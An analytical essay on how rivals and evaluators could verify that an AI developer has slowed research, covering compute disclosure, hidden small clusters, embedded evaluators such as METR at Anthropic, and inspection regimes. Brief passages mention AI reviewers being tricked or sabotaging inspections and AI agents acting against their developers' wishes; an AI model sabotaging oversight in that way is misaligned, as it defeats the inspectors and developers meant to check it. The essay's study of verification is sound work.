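If a graph shows a company's loss falling over time, a rival can't tell from it whether the company has better methods or paid for a bigger training run. If the company also disclosed how much compute it used, the rival could compare the result with its own curve of loss against compute. If the rival found that its own methods would need three times as many operations to reach the same loss, it would know that a threefold saving in compute is possible.

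A company that published its loss at fixed compute to prove that it had slowed down might help its rivals speed up, even if it kept its methods secret. Epoch AI describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one company's breakthrough convinces others that a result is possible and they work hard to reproduce it. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute.

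Anthropic has come close to publishing both figures. McCandlish's statement about training compute came out on the same day as Kaplan's graph, which includes three unreleased models from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in Chinese, describes a large drop in loss for the November model and a clear rise in capability over Claude Fable 5.2. Rivals now know that Anthropic has made a substantial advance since its last release. But they can't work out how efficient its methods are, because Anthropic measures loss on its own data and McCandlish gave a ceiling on compute for most models rather than a figure for each.

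### What an auditor would need

An auditor working inside the company could calculate the efficiency gain and publish only that figure, or only whether it stayed below an agreed rate. The auditor would need test text that none of the models had trained on, ideally written after the company collected its training data, and should keep that text private. The auditor should also calculate loss per character, so that a change of tokenizer doesn't affect the comparison.

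The company would preserve last year's training recipe, including its code, settings and data. The auditor would have the company train models of several sizes with both the old recipe and the current one, and would check the number of operations in the compute logs. By comparing the results, the auditor could calculate how much compute the new recipe saves at each size and whether the saving grows with scale. If the company used a stronger model to write some of the new training data, the auditor should report the compute used to generate that data separately.

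This needn't take much compute. On chips that perform as DeepSeek's did, training one model each with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations would take about 0.9 million chip-hours. Doing this for both recipes would take 1.8 million, less than 1% of what a site with 100,000 chips can provide in 90 days. If the company already had trustworthy records of the older runs, it would need only half as many chip-hours. The auditor would still have to extrapolate to frontier scale, where a method might help more than it did in the tests.

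The auditor would also have to check that the recipe it was given was the company's latest. If the company's newest large model predicts text much better than the curve implies for its compute, the company has probably used something the auditor hasn't seen. Scher suggests that an AI could review a developer's code and report only findings relevant to an agreement, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the AI reviewed all the code and did it well.

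The figure would cover only pre-training. An auditor could include post-training by fixing the total compute for both stages and comparing test scores instead of loss, but the result would then share the weaknesses of capability tests. The figure would also cover only the methods in the company's current recipe, so it would not reflect a better method that researchers had found in small experiments and set aside for later.

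## Whether research could continue unseen while large training runs are paused

Suppose a company stops all its large training runs for a year, and an auditor confirms it. The company's researchers could spend that year finding better methods in small experiments, then put everything they had found into the next large run. The argument that a rival should worry about this has four premises:

1. Researchers can find useful methods with very little compute.
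2. Inspectors can't reliably find or count clusters of chips that small.
3. Methods that work in small experiments also work at full scale.
4. The company can use the methods later.

If all four are true, a verified pause on large runs doesn't show that research has slowed.

Research could continue during a pause even if some of the premises behind that conclusion failed. If the pause stops only large runs, the company can do its small experiments openly on its declared chips, so it doesn't matter whether inspectors could find a hidden cluster. Only some of the methods it tests have to work at full scale. Inspectors' ability to find small clusters would matter more under stricter rules that restrict the research itself.

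### How much compute it takes to find a new method

Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in all the reported experiments, and calculated the combined speed of the chips. The inventors of the transformer, for instance, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

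He then asked which of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed under a strict limit on computing. About half would have remained possible with either no more than eight H100s or no more than about 10²¹ operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Eight H100s running at 30% of their peak speed perform that many operations in about five days.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations. Most of these were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so the researchers already knew the resulting model would be just as good and only had to test the speed. But some tests needed many chips for a short time. To test one way of splitting a model across chips, researchers used hardware as fast as about 480 H100s. Only about a third of the 36 fall under both limits.

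Of the 18 innovations that took more than 10²¹ operations, 15 date from 2022 or later. All eight innovations from 2024 exceeded that level, with a median of about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Eight H100s would need about 19 months to perform that many operations, but a hundred would need less than seven weeks.

Excluding innovations that took almost no computation, Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. If both trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s. That is only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

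These figures could be wrong in either direction. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the researchers built on, and later tests at larger scale, so the true amounts are higher. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. With less, they would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. The list also excludes anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret, and it excludes post-training, which is a serious gap because so much progress now comes from it.

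Barnett showed that a limit on the size of experiments has to be extremely low to block most new methods. The most demanding of the 36 innovations on his list took about 4 × 10²³ operations in total, so a pause on runs above 10²⁵ wouldn't have stopped any of them. But his result doesn't mean that a company with eight chips could keep up half its usual pace. The innovations came from many separate teams over about a decade, and he counted each of them once, however much compute it saved.

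### Whether inspectors could find a small cluster

Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable". It is more than an ordinary consumer owns, but he knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. He says he hasn't analysed the question in detail.

The usual proposal is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret sites. Scher and Thiergart prefer this because few companies make the chips, while a hidden data centre may be hard to detect. They think inspectors might have to monitor sites with perhaps as few as 5,000 chips, because several such sites could be used together for one large run. But a count accurate enough to reveal 5,000 missing chips may still miss a cluster of eight. If inspectors could account for 99.9% of a million chips, the missing thousand could make up 125 such clusters.

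An auditor could also easily miss a few small experiments on a company's declared chips, even if the company hid nothing. Even if the auditor achieved the 6% error that Larsen and Dean hope for, that could mean 60,000 chips at a company with a million, enough for 7,500 small clusters.

The premise is therefore true of very small clusters. It gets weaker as research needs more chips, and by Barnett's trend it will need many more by 2028. Scher also expects researchers with few resources to make slow progress at best, unless they find an entirely new approach. A frontier developer has better researchers, but inspectors already know about it, and it generally keeps to the law.

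### Many ideas fail at full scale

The claim that results from small experiments carry over to large runs is the weakest part of the argument. Scher cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google, who say that many ideas that work well in small experiments scale poorly, so researchers need larger tests to identify the promising ones.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose value depends on scale: the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. By Barnett's count, working out that balance took about 2,600 times as many operations as inventing the transformer. A handful of chips was enough to invent the transformer but far too few to work out the balance. The first small experiments with the transformer also couldn't show how large its advantage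 would become.

Other methods help models of any size. Examples in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* include rotary embeddings, which represent the order of words, and FlashAttention, which speeds up one of a model's main calculations. Researchers limited to small experiments would probably look for more methods like these.

When a method does depend on scale, the company can't confirm that it works until large runs resume. Suppose its researchers find 50 methods that look good in small tests, of which ten would work in a frontier model. After the pause, they would still have to spend time and compute finding out which ten. The software overhang that worries Lifland would still exist, but it would be smaller than the number of discoveries suggests, and the company would take longer to use it.

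How much research could continue depends on what counts as a large run. Under a limit of 10²⁵ operations, a company could still test a method in a run of 10²⁴, which is 1% of a run of 10²⁶ and probably large enough to rule out most bad ideas. Under a much lower limit, researchers would have to guess which methods work at larger scales, but inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the company's computing time to enforce it.

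### The dispute over whether compute limits research

Even if a small experiment can produce a useful method, a company may need many experiments to keep up its pace. Researchers disagree about how far better thinking can replace testing. The question first arose in a debate about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would supply almost unlimited research labour while the number of chips stayed the same. The answer also affects how much a company loses when a pause restricts its experiments.

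Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond by using 2% more chips per researcher, σ is 2, and the two inputs are substitutes. If they use only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5, and the inputs are complements, which means that having more of one is of limited use without more of the other. When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling on how fast research can go with a fixed amount of compute, however many researchers join. If both inputs start out equally important:

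highest possible speed = 2^(σ/(1−σ)) × the present speed

With σ at 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the speed of research. At 0.7 the maximum is about five times the present speed, and at 0.83 it is about 30 times.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one company in one year. They got two completely different answers:

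| What researchers need to test ideas | Estimate of σ | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | Labour can easily replace compute |
| Experiments close in size to the largest training runs | −0.10 (in effect zero) | Labour can hardly replace experiments at all |

The models differ because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment nearly as large as the largest training runs. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, which makes compute and researchers look like substitutes. But the largest runs grew so fast that an experiment nearly that large became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as if they couldn't do without such experiments.

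The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. For the model with near-frontier experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments a company could run never changed. They admit that their estimate for that model could therefore be badly wrong.

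Tom Davidson had argued against a strong compute bottleneck four months earlier, in a rough note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was replying to Epoch AI, which had used a σ of 0.7 taken from data on American manufacturing. Davidson finds the resulting ceiling of five or six times implausibly low. He argues that unlimited superhuman researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, and improve every piece of software the company uses, while a factory has no comparable options. He thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. At those values, compute would hardly slow an intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well slow it later.

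The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous decade, so researchers could run fewer experiments near that scale. Progress in algorithms still didn't slow down, which is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from experiments that are small relative to the largest runs. But total compute rose throughout that decade, so this evidence can't show what would happen if research compute stopped growing or fell.

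More recent work hasn't resolved the dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include both Whitfill and Wu, calls the 2025 estimates inconclusive. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also describe the evidence as mixed. They think the main unknown is whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If experiments do have to grow that way, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion.

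A pause on large runs makes a bottleneck less likely, whichever model is right. If the largest run stays the same size for a year while the company triples its chips, the company can run three times as many experiments at any given fraction of that size. Researchers who need near-frontier experiments could therefore run more of them, unless the pause also covered experiments that large.

A cap on all research compute slows research a great deal if labour can't replace compute, however good the researchers are. If labour can replace it, the company could make up some of the loss with more people. Using more AI agents instead would take more chips, which would count towards the cap.

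### Whether the company could use what it found

A new method is of limited value to a frontier developer until it is used in a large model, which requires a large cluster that inspectors would probably know about. Scher proposes that inspectors keep the results of forbidden research out of training runs on these clusters. Before training a model on a monitored cluster, the company would submit all the code for the run. A reviewer, probably automated, would check that every method in the code was already known or had no bearing on frontier AI.

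Suppose a company files its current training recipe on the day a pause begins. Four months later it submits a run that uses a new rule for updating the model's parameters. The reviewer finds the rule in neither the recipe nor any published work, so the run can't go ahead. The company may have discovered the rule on eight undisclosed chips, but it can't use it on the hundred thousand it declared. This check works without finding the small cluster, which is the hardest problem in verification.

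The check works only on monitored chips, so a secret data centre could both develop a method and use it. A very small site with eight H100s could do only about 7.6 × 10²² operations in a year, some 1,300 times too few for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If methods became three times as efficient every year, closing that gap would take six and a half years, and small experiments alone probably couldn't sustain that rate. A secret site with thousands of chips would be much more dangerous.

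Better training data would also be harder to detect than new code. Scher notes that researchers have proposed ways to prove which data went into a model, but these aren't ready for use. Even with such proof, inspectors would need a rule for deciding when data was too good. Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model, don't involve training. A company could use these immediately unless inspectors also monitored how it ran its models.

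A code review would be a heavy burden on companies that pause voluntarily. It makes sense only if they have agreed not to use new methods, which is a much bigger commitment than cancelling large runs. The review could also delay safety work that happens to improve a model's other abilities.

If the pause is temporary, the review only delays the company's use of what it has learned. Once the pause ends, the company can use all of it, unless the agreement keeps some methods off limits or lets companies introduce them gradually. A rival that wants to know how much the company has learned would have to ask about the research itself.

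### When AI does the research

A human researcher can think about a new method for weeks without using a chip, but an AI researcher uses chips both to think and to test its ideas. As AI does more of a company's research, a full account of the company's compute therefore covers more of that research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

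The number of chips also limits how many AI researchers a company can run. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models what happens when AI becomes able to do more kinds of research task but the number of chips stays the same. The company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks, and that labour grows only if each chip gets more done. Drawing on several published estimates, he uses a central estimate of about 2.5-fold growth in this efficiency a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. A company that froze its research chips for a year could therefore have two and a half times as much AI labour running on them by the end.

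This may or may not be enough for research to keep accelerating with no new chips. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so AI labour has to grow fast enough to make up for it. In Tadepalli's simulations, both the range of tasks and the efficiency improved fast enough in 49% of cases, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of cases. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could slow research further.

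Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research would accelerate by itself if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%. On these figures, a company that stopped adding chips and people in 2026 would keep improving its models, but at a falling rate. They think the gain has been rising, however, so this may not be true for much longer.

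AI researchers would also make a hidden project easier to staff. The project would involve fewer people, and so fewer potential whistleblowers.

By a rough calculation, a cluster of eight H100 chips could do the work of nearly a hundred researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do one researcher's work for a day. OpenAI could therefore match the labour of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, which gives about 12 researchers per chip. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert exists and needs no more computing power to run than today's models. It also leaves no chips for testing the AI's ideas, and the need for experiments would probably limit such a cluster much more than a shortage of labour.

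Inspectors could look directly for this work on declared chips. Scher suggests using automated classifiers to check what people ask AI models to do and what the models produce. AI companies already use similar software to detect other kinds of misuse. But it would be hard to prove to an outsider that the classifiers checked everything. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so even a small unmonitored share of them could be enough for a lot of forbidden work.

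Companies could make their compute accounts more useful by separating the chips that run AI researchers from those that run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute any company uses to run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want companies to report the split to governments and auditors, because it would help determine how much compute limits research. The split would also help a rival interpret a cut in compute. If a company halved its experiments but doubled the chips running its AI researchers, it might have found a way to do more research with fewer experiments. If it reduced both, it would almost certainly have slowed down, unless its AI researchers had become much more efficient.

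### Which pauses could fail in this way

The argument holds for a pause that stops only large training runs. The company can keep looking for new methods with nearly all of its people and chips, without hiding anything. It can't confirm that its discoveries work at full scale, and its researchers go without the next model for a while. These are real drawbacks, but a rival can't conclude that research has slowed just because an auditor reports no large runs.

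Hidden research compute weakens a verified cap on all research compute much less. In the earlier example, cutting research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute slowed it to 55% of its old pace, by Gan's square-root rule. If the company secretly used another 1% of its compute for research, the pace would rise to only 56%, so a rival that believed the report would slightly overestimate the slowdown.

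The same 1% matters far more if the company claims to have switched off its chips. Research should then have almost stopped, but the hidden chips would keep it going at about 12% of its old pace, which adds up to about three weeks of normal progress over six months. If AI did all the research and its output grew in direct proportion to its compute, the pace would be only about 1.5% of the old one, or less than three days of normal progress over the same period.

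At a company with a million chips, 1% is 10,000 chips. That is twice the size of the sites that Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding it. They probably couldn't find a cluster of eight chips, but by the same square-root rule it would sustain research at only about 0.35% of the old pace, or less than a day of normal progress in six months. Nobody has tested the rule in conditions this far from normal. It also describes only average progress, so a few researchers with eight chips might still find something as important as the transformer.

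## What evaluators inside the company can confirm

A company can publish accurate figures for its compute, staff and test scores and still leave out a project. Someone who sees only those figures can't tell that a project is missing or what the company's staff and AI agents are working on.

An evaluator working inside the company has a better chance of confirming a slowdown than one outside it. A research project needs chips, people, code and meetings, so the evaluator can look for traces of it in several kinds of record and compare them. If forty engineers discuss a new training method every week and the compute report contains no experiments on it, the report is probably incomplete. The evaluator can also ask a researcher what an experiment is for, which may settle whether it counts as safety work faster than a written definition would.

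Access can also give evaluators more precise figures. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put its research speed-up at a factor of less than two. METR also read the private version and, as Brinsa reports, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. A rival who read only the public version could have guessed 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

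### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their job is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

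The access had begun by October 15, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace. They have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

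*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR can therefore publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes, but may have to leave out facts that led to it.

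METR did most of its assessment of how fast Anthropic is advancing before the new access began, but on similar terms. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until October 29. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The assessment was the first large result from this kind of access, and it found that Anthropic had sped up.

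Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published assessment, but METR had kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the removed material was hard even to describe without revealing it.

Even with access, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put together the removed evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An evaluator inside one company can't easily settle this, because the answer depends partly on how competitors train their models.

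### What OpenAI and the White House accord promise

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. This access bears on the worry that nobody outside a company has tested its best model, although METR still depended on each company to identify that model. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

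The contrast with November may come from the difference in subject. The earlier report was about the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. To explain how fast a company is advancing, an evaluator has to discuss its methods, compute and unreleased results, the information competitors most want. Evidence of a slowdown would probably raise the same problem.

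On September 29, the heads of six companies, or in OpenAI's case its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checking that it sets out:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks those controls.
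3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

OpenAI has therefore promised to let an outsider check its safety controls. That is a smaller promise than Anthropic's, since an auditor could assess controls without an employee's access. The four layers also don't include any check on how fast a company is advancing, so a developer could satisfy all of them without slowing down.

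The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms in much the same way and adds that companies were to press ahead. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to withdraw access when findings are inconvenient.

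Companies sometimes withhold voluntary access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The UK AI Security Institute later tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, but a rival relying on such tests would want to know in advance that they will happen.

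### Whole-lab inspection

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, propose much more extensive access. They would send in human inspectors and give up the secrecy of what the chips are doing. They are responding to people who think that a slowdown agreed between the United States and China must wait for years of work on monitoring technology, most of which is meant to let inspectors check what chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets.

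Under one proposal, two countries would each place inspectors inside the other's frontier AI developers. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and compute records, and could walk around offices and data centres and question staff. They would see about as much as the company's head of security does.

The inspectors could then enforce detailed rules. To limit automated AI research, they would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether each was capabilities research. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or stop agents from starting training runs. They could also read post-training data to see which skills a company was trying to improve, and allow training only on certain subjects, such as medicine or resistance to misuse.

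Choussat and Khoja say that none of this needs new technology, which is largely true for the records. They say most AI companies already save logs of their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes, so giving an inspector access could be as simple as granting read-only permission.

Reading all those records is harder. METR's assessment of one company's speed took 2.5 people eleven weeks, while whole-lab inspectors would have to watch thousands of projects continuously. Choussat and Khoja suggest having AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, search the records for possible violations. Such agents exist, but nobody has shown that they would do this reliably. Scher points out that an AI reviewer might be tricked into missing something or might try to sabotage the inspection. The risk of sabotage seems greater if the company under inspection supplies the AI.

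One of the proposed rules needs better technology. Choussat and Khoja want inspectors to measure how much post-training improves a model and to block it if it improves too much. Current tests can't reliably measure that improvement, because a model's score shows only the minimum it can do. Inspectors could more reliably limit the compute and data that go into post-training.

The plan also covers hidden projects, which inspectors at known companies wouldn't see. Choussat and Khoja would require the main chipmakers to hand over production and sales records, compare the total with the chips that known projects declare, and check satellite images and electricity use. These methods already exist and could probably reveal a large secret project, but they would easily miss a small one.

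They compare their plan to the arms control inspections in which Americans and Russians visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand. Those visits show that enemies can accept intrusive inspection. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, while someone who reads an AI company's code learns exactly how it builds its models.

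### Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms

Scher catalogued 28 ways to verify that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, or to make such research less likely. He divided them into four groups: eight for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring known developers, five for checking what declared chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Within each group he ranked them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. He wrote with a treaty between governments in mind, but companies could adopt several of the mechanisms without one.

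These six reveal the most about what researchers are doing:

| Mechanism | Scher's ranking | A precedent he cites |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | 1st of 8 for secret projects | US rewards for reporting financial fraud |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | 4th of 8 for secret projects | Chemical weapons inspections |
| Code review by AI | 1st of 12 for known developers | Automated searches for software bugs |
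| Full-time auditors on site | 2nd of 12 for known developers | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants since 1978 |
| Statements signed by several employees | 6th of 12 for known developers | Executives' certification of company accounts |
| Research plans filed in advance | 7th of 12 for known developers | Registration of clinical trials |

A whistleblower scheme needs a safe and preferably anonymous way to report, and a good reason to use it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report fraud between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For secret government projects, Scher suggests offering asylum to the whistleblower's family as well.

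Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a breach when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that nobody reports it is about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). With 20 people, it is about 82%. Whistleblowers are therefore a strong check on a company that needs hundreds of researchers to advance, but a much weaker one if AI agents take over most of the work.

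Interviews can get information from people who wouldn't come forward but would hesitate to lie when asked directly. Inspectors would ask researchers whether they had done any forbidden work since the rules took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way or planned. This would cost little, and a company that wanted to lie would have to involve several people or keep them ignorant. The scheme is weak against the second approach, because a division head can honestly sign a false statement about work in another division. Scher thinks a highly competent cheat would get around the requirement. It would work better with personal penalties, as in American law on company accounts, which requires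 chief executives and finance chiefs to certify the figures each quarter and makes it a crime to knowingly certify false ones.

Filing research plans in advance mostly prevents accidental breaches, since a reviewer can object before the work starts. Also, if an auditor finds a large experiment that appears in no plan, the company can't easily claim to have misunderstood which research the rules allowed. But it is hard to predict what research will lead to, so some plans that look harmless would turn out to matter a great deal.

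The AI that reviews a developer's code could also screen its experiment logs and research documents. Scher considers automated methods like this the best way to monitor known developers, ahead of human auditors. He admits that they are less ready than signed statements, interviews and whistleblower schemes, which companies could begin using almost immediately.

His main conclusion is that secret data centres remain the hardest problem, especially once AI can do the research. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies have the best chance of finding them.

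This problem is probably smaller for a company trying to reassure its rivals than for a government. A company has to buy or rent its chips, pay for electricity and account for both, so an evaluator with access to its finances could compare the spending with the declared chips. Anthropic is now a listed company, so to hide chips it would also have to mislead its accountants and shareholders. The cost of a small cluster could still go unnoticed among other spending.

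### The cost in lost secrets

The most common objection to this access is that it could speed up the rivals it is meant to reassure. The UK House of Commons committee responsible for business and science asked for the full version of METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying that the missing information could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

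Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are already leaking. Researchers move between companies, publish papers and post breakthroughs where hundreds of colleagues can read them, and a determined government could bribe an insider or break into the network. On this view, inspection would do little additional harm because a rival government would soon learn the important methods anyway.

That argument is stronger for China than for OpenAI and Anthropic. American companies learn from each other when staff change jobs, but they don't normally bribe each other's employees, and a method that takes a year to leak still gives its inventor a year's lead. The argument also depends on security staying poor, but Anthropic has just delayed a training run partly to improve its security.

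An evaluator can protect a developer's secrets by reporting only conclusions, and Anthropic explained its approach in roughly these terms in its October announcement. The company shows evaluators sensitive details of its compute and training that it won't publish, and the evaluators share their reasoned conclusions and what evidence they can. This way, only a few people learn the secrets instead of the whole industry.

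The evaluators then become targets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Letting METR's staff work on Anthropic's own equipment should reduce this risk, since less data has to leave the company.

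On the day of White's refusal, Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons committee, proposed as a compromise that Anthropic give the committee the full assessment in confidence by December 11. He argued that commercial secrecy justifies withholding material from publication but not from a body responsible for scrutinising AI. A second trusted reader could tell rivals whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence without revealing it to them.

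### Why a rival might believe an evaluator

A rival who never sees the data can still learn from an evaluator's statement, for the same reason it can learn from a company's own report. If an evaluator confirms 90% of real slowdowns and 10% of false ones, a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 9, which would raise a rival's confidence from 50% to 90%.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the evaluator is too close to the company and would confirm a slowdown whether or not it had happened. The evaluator would then confirm 92% of real slowdowns (0.8 × 90% + 20%) and 28% of false ones (0.8 × 10% + 20%). The ratio falls to about 3.3 and the rival's confidence to 77%. Even if better methods eliminated honest mistakes, the ratio would be only 5, so a rival should care at least as much about the evaluator's independence as about its skill.

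Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails this test. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would force METR to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them.

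The last point is hard to dispute while the arrangement is voluntary. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, yet METR's team works in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, for as long as Anthropic allows. The ties between staff are also a fair concern, but in May METR publicly concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, which is evidence that METR doesn't approve whatever it sees. That criticism also makes METR more believable if it later reports something reassuring.

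*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult scientific questions and tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is friendly to the company. Cotra adds that companies learn about each other's work mainly through publication, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Anthropic's removals conflict directly with her proposal, and they matter more when an evaluator's conclusion depends more on judgement.

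Cotra also warns that most of companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. A promise to slow down can be more precise. For example, METR could give yes-or-no answers about whether Anthropic had kept to its January start for pre-training and its 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research. The answers would require little scientific judgement and give competitors almost no help in building a model.
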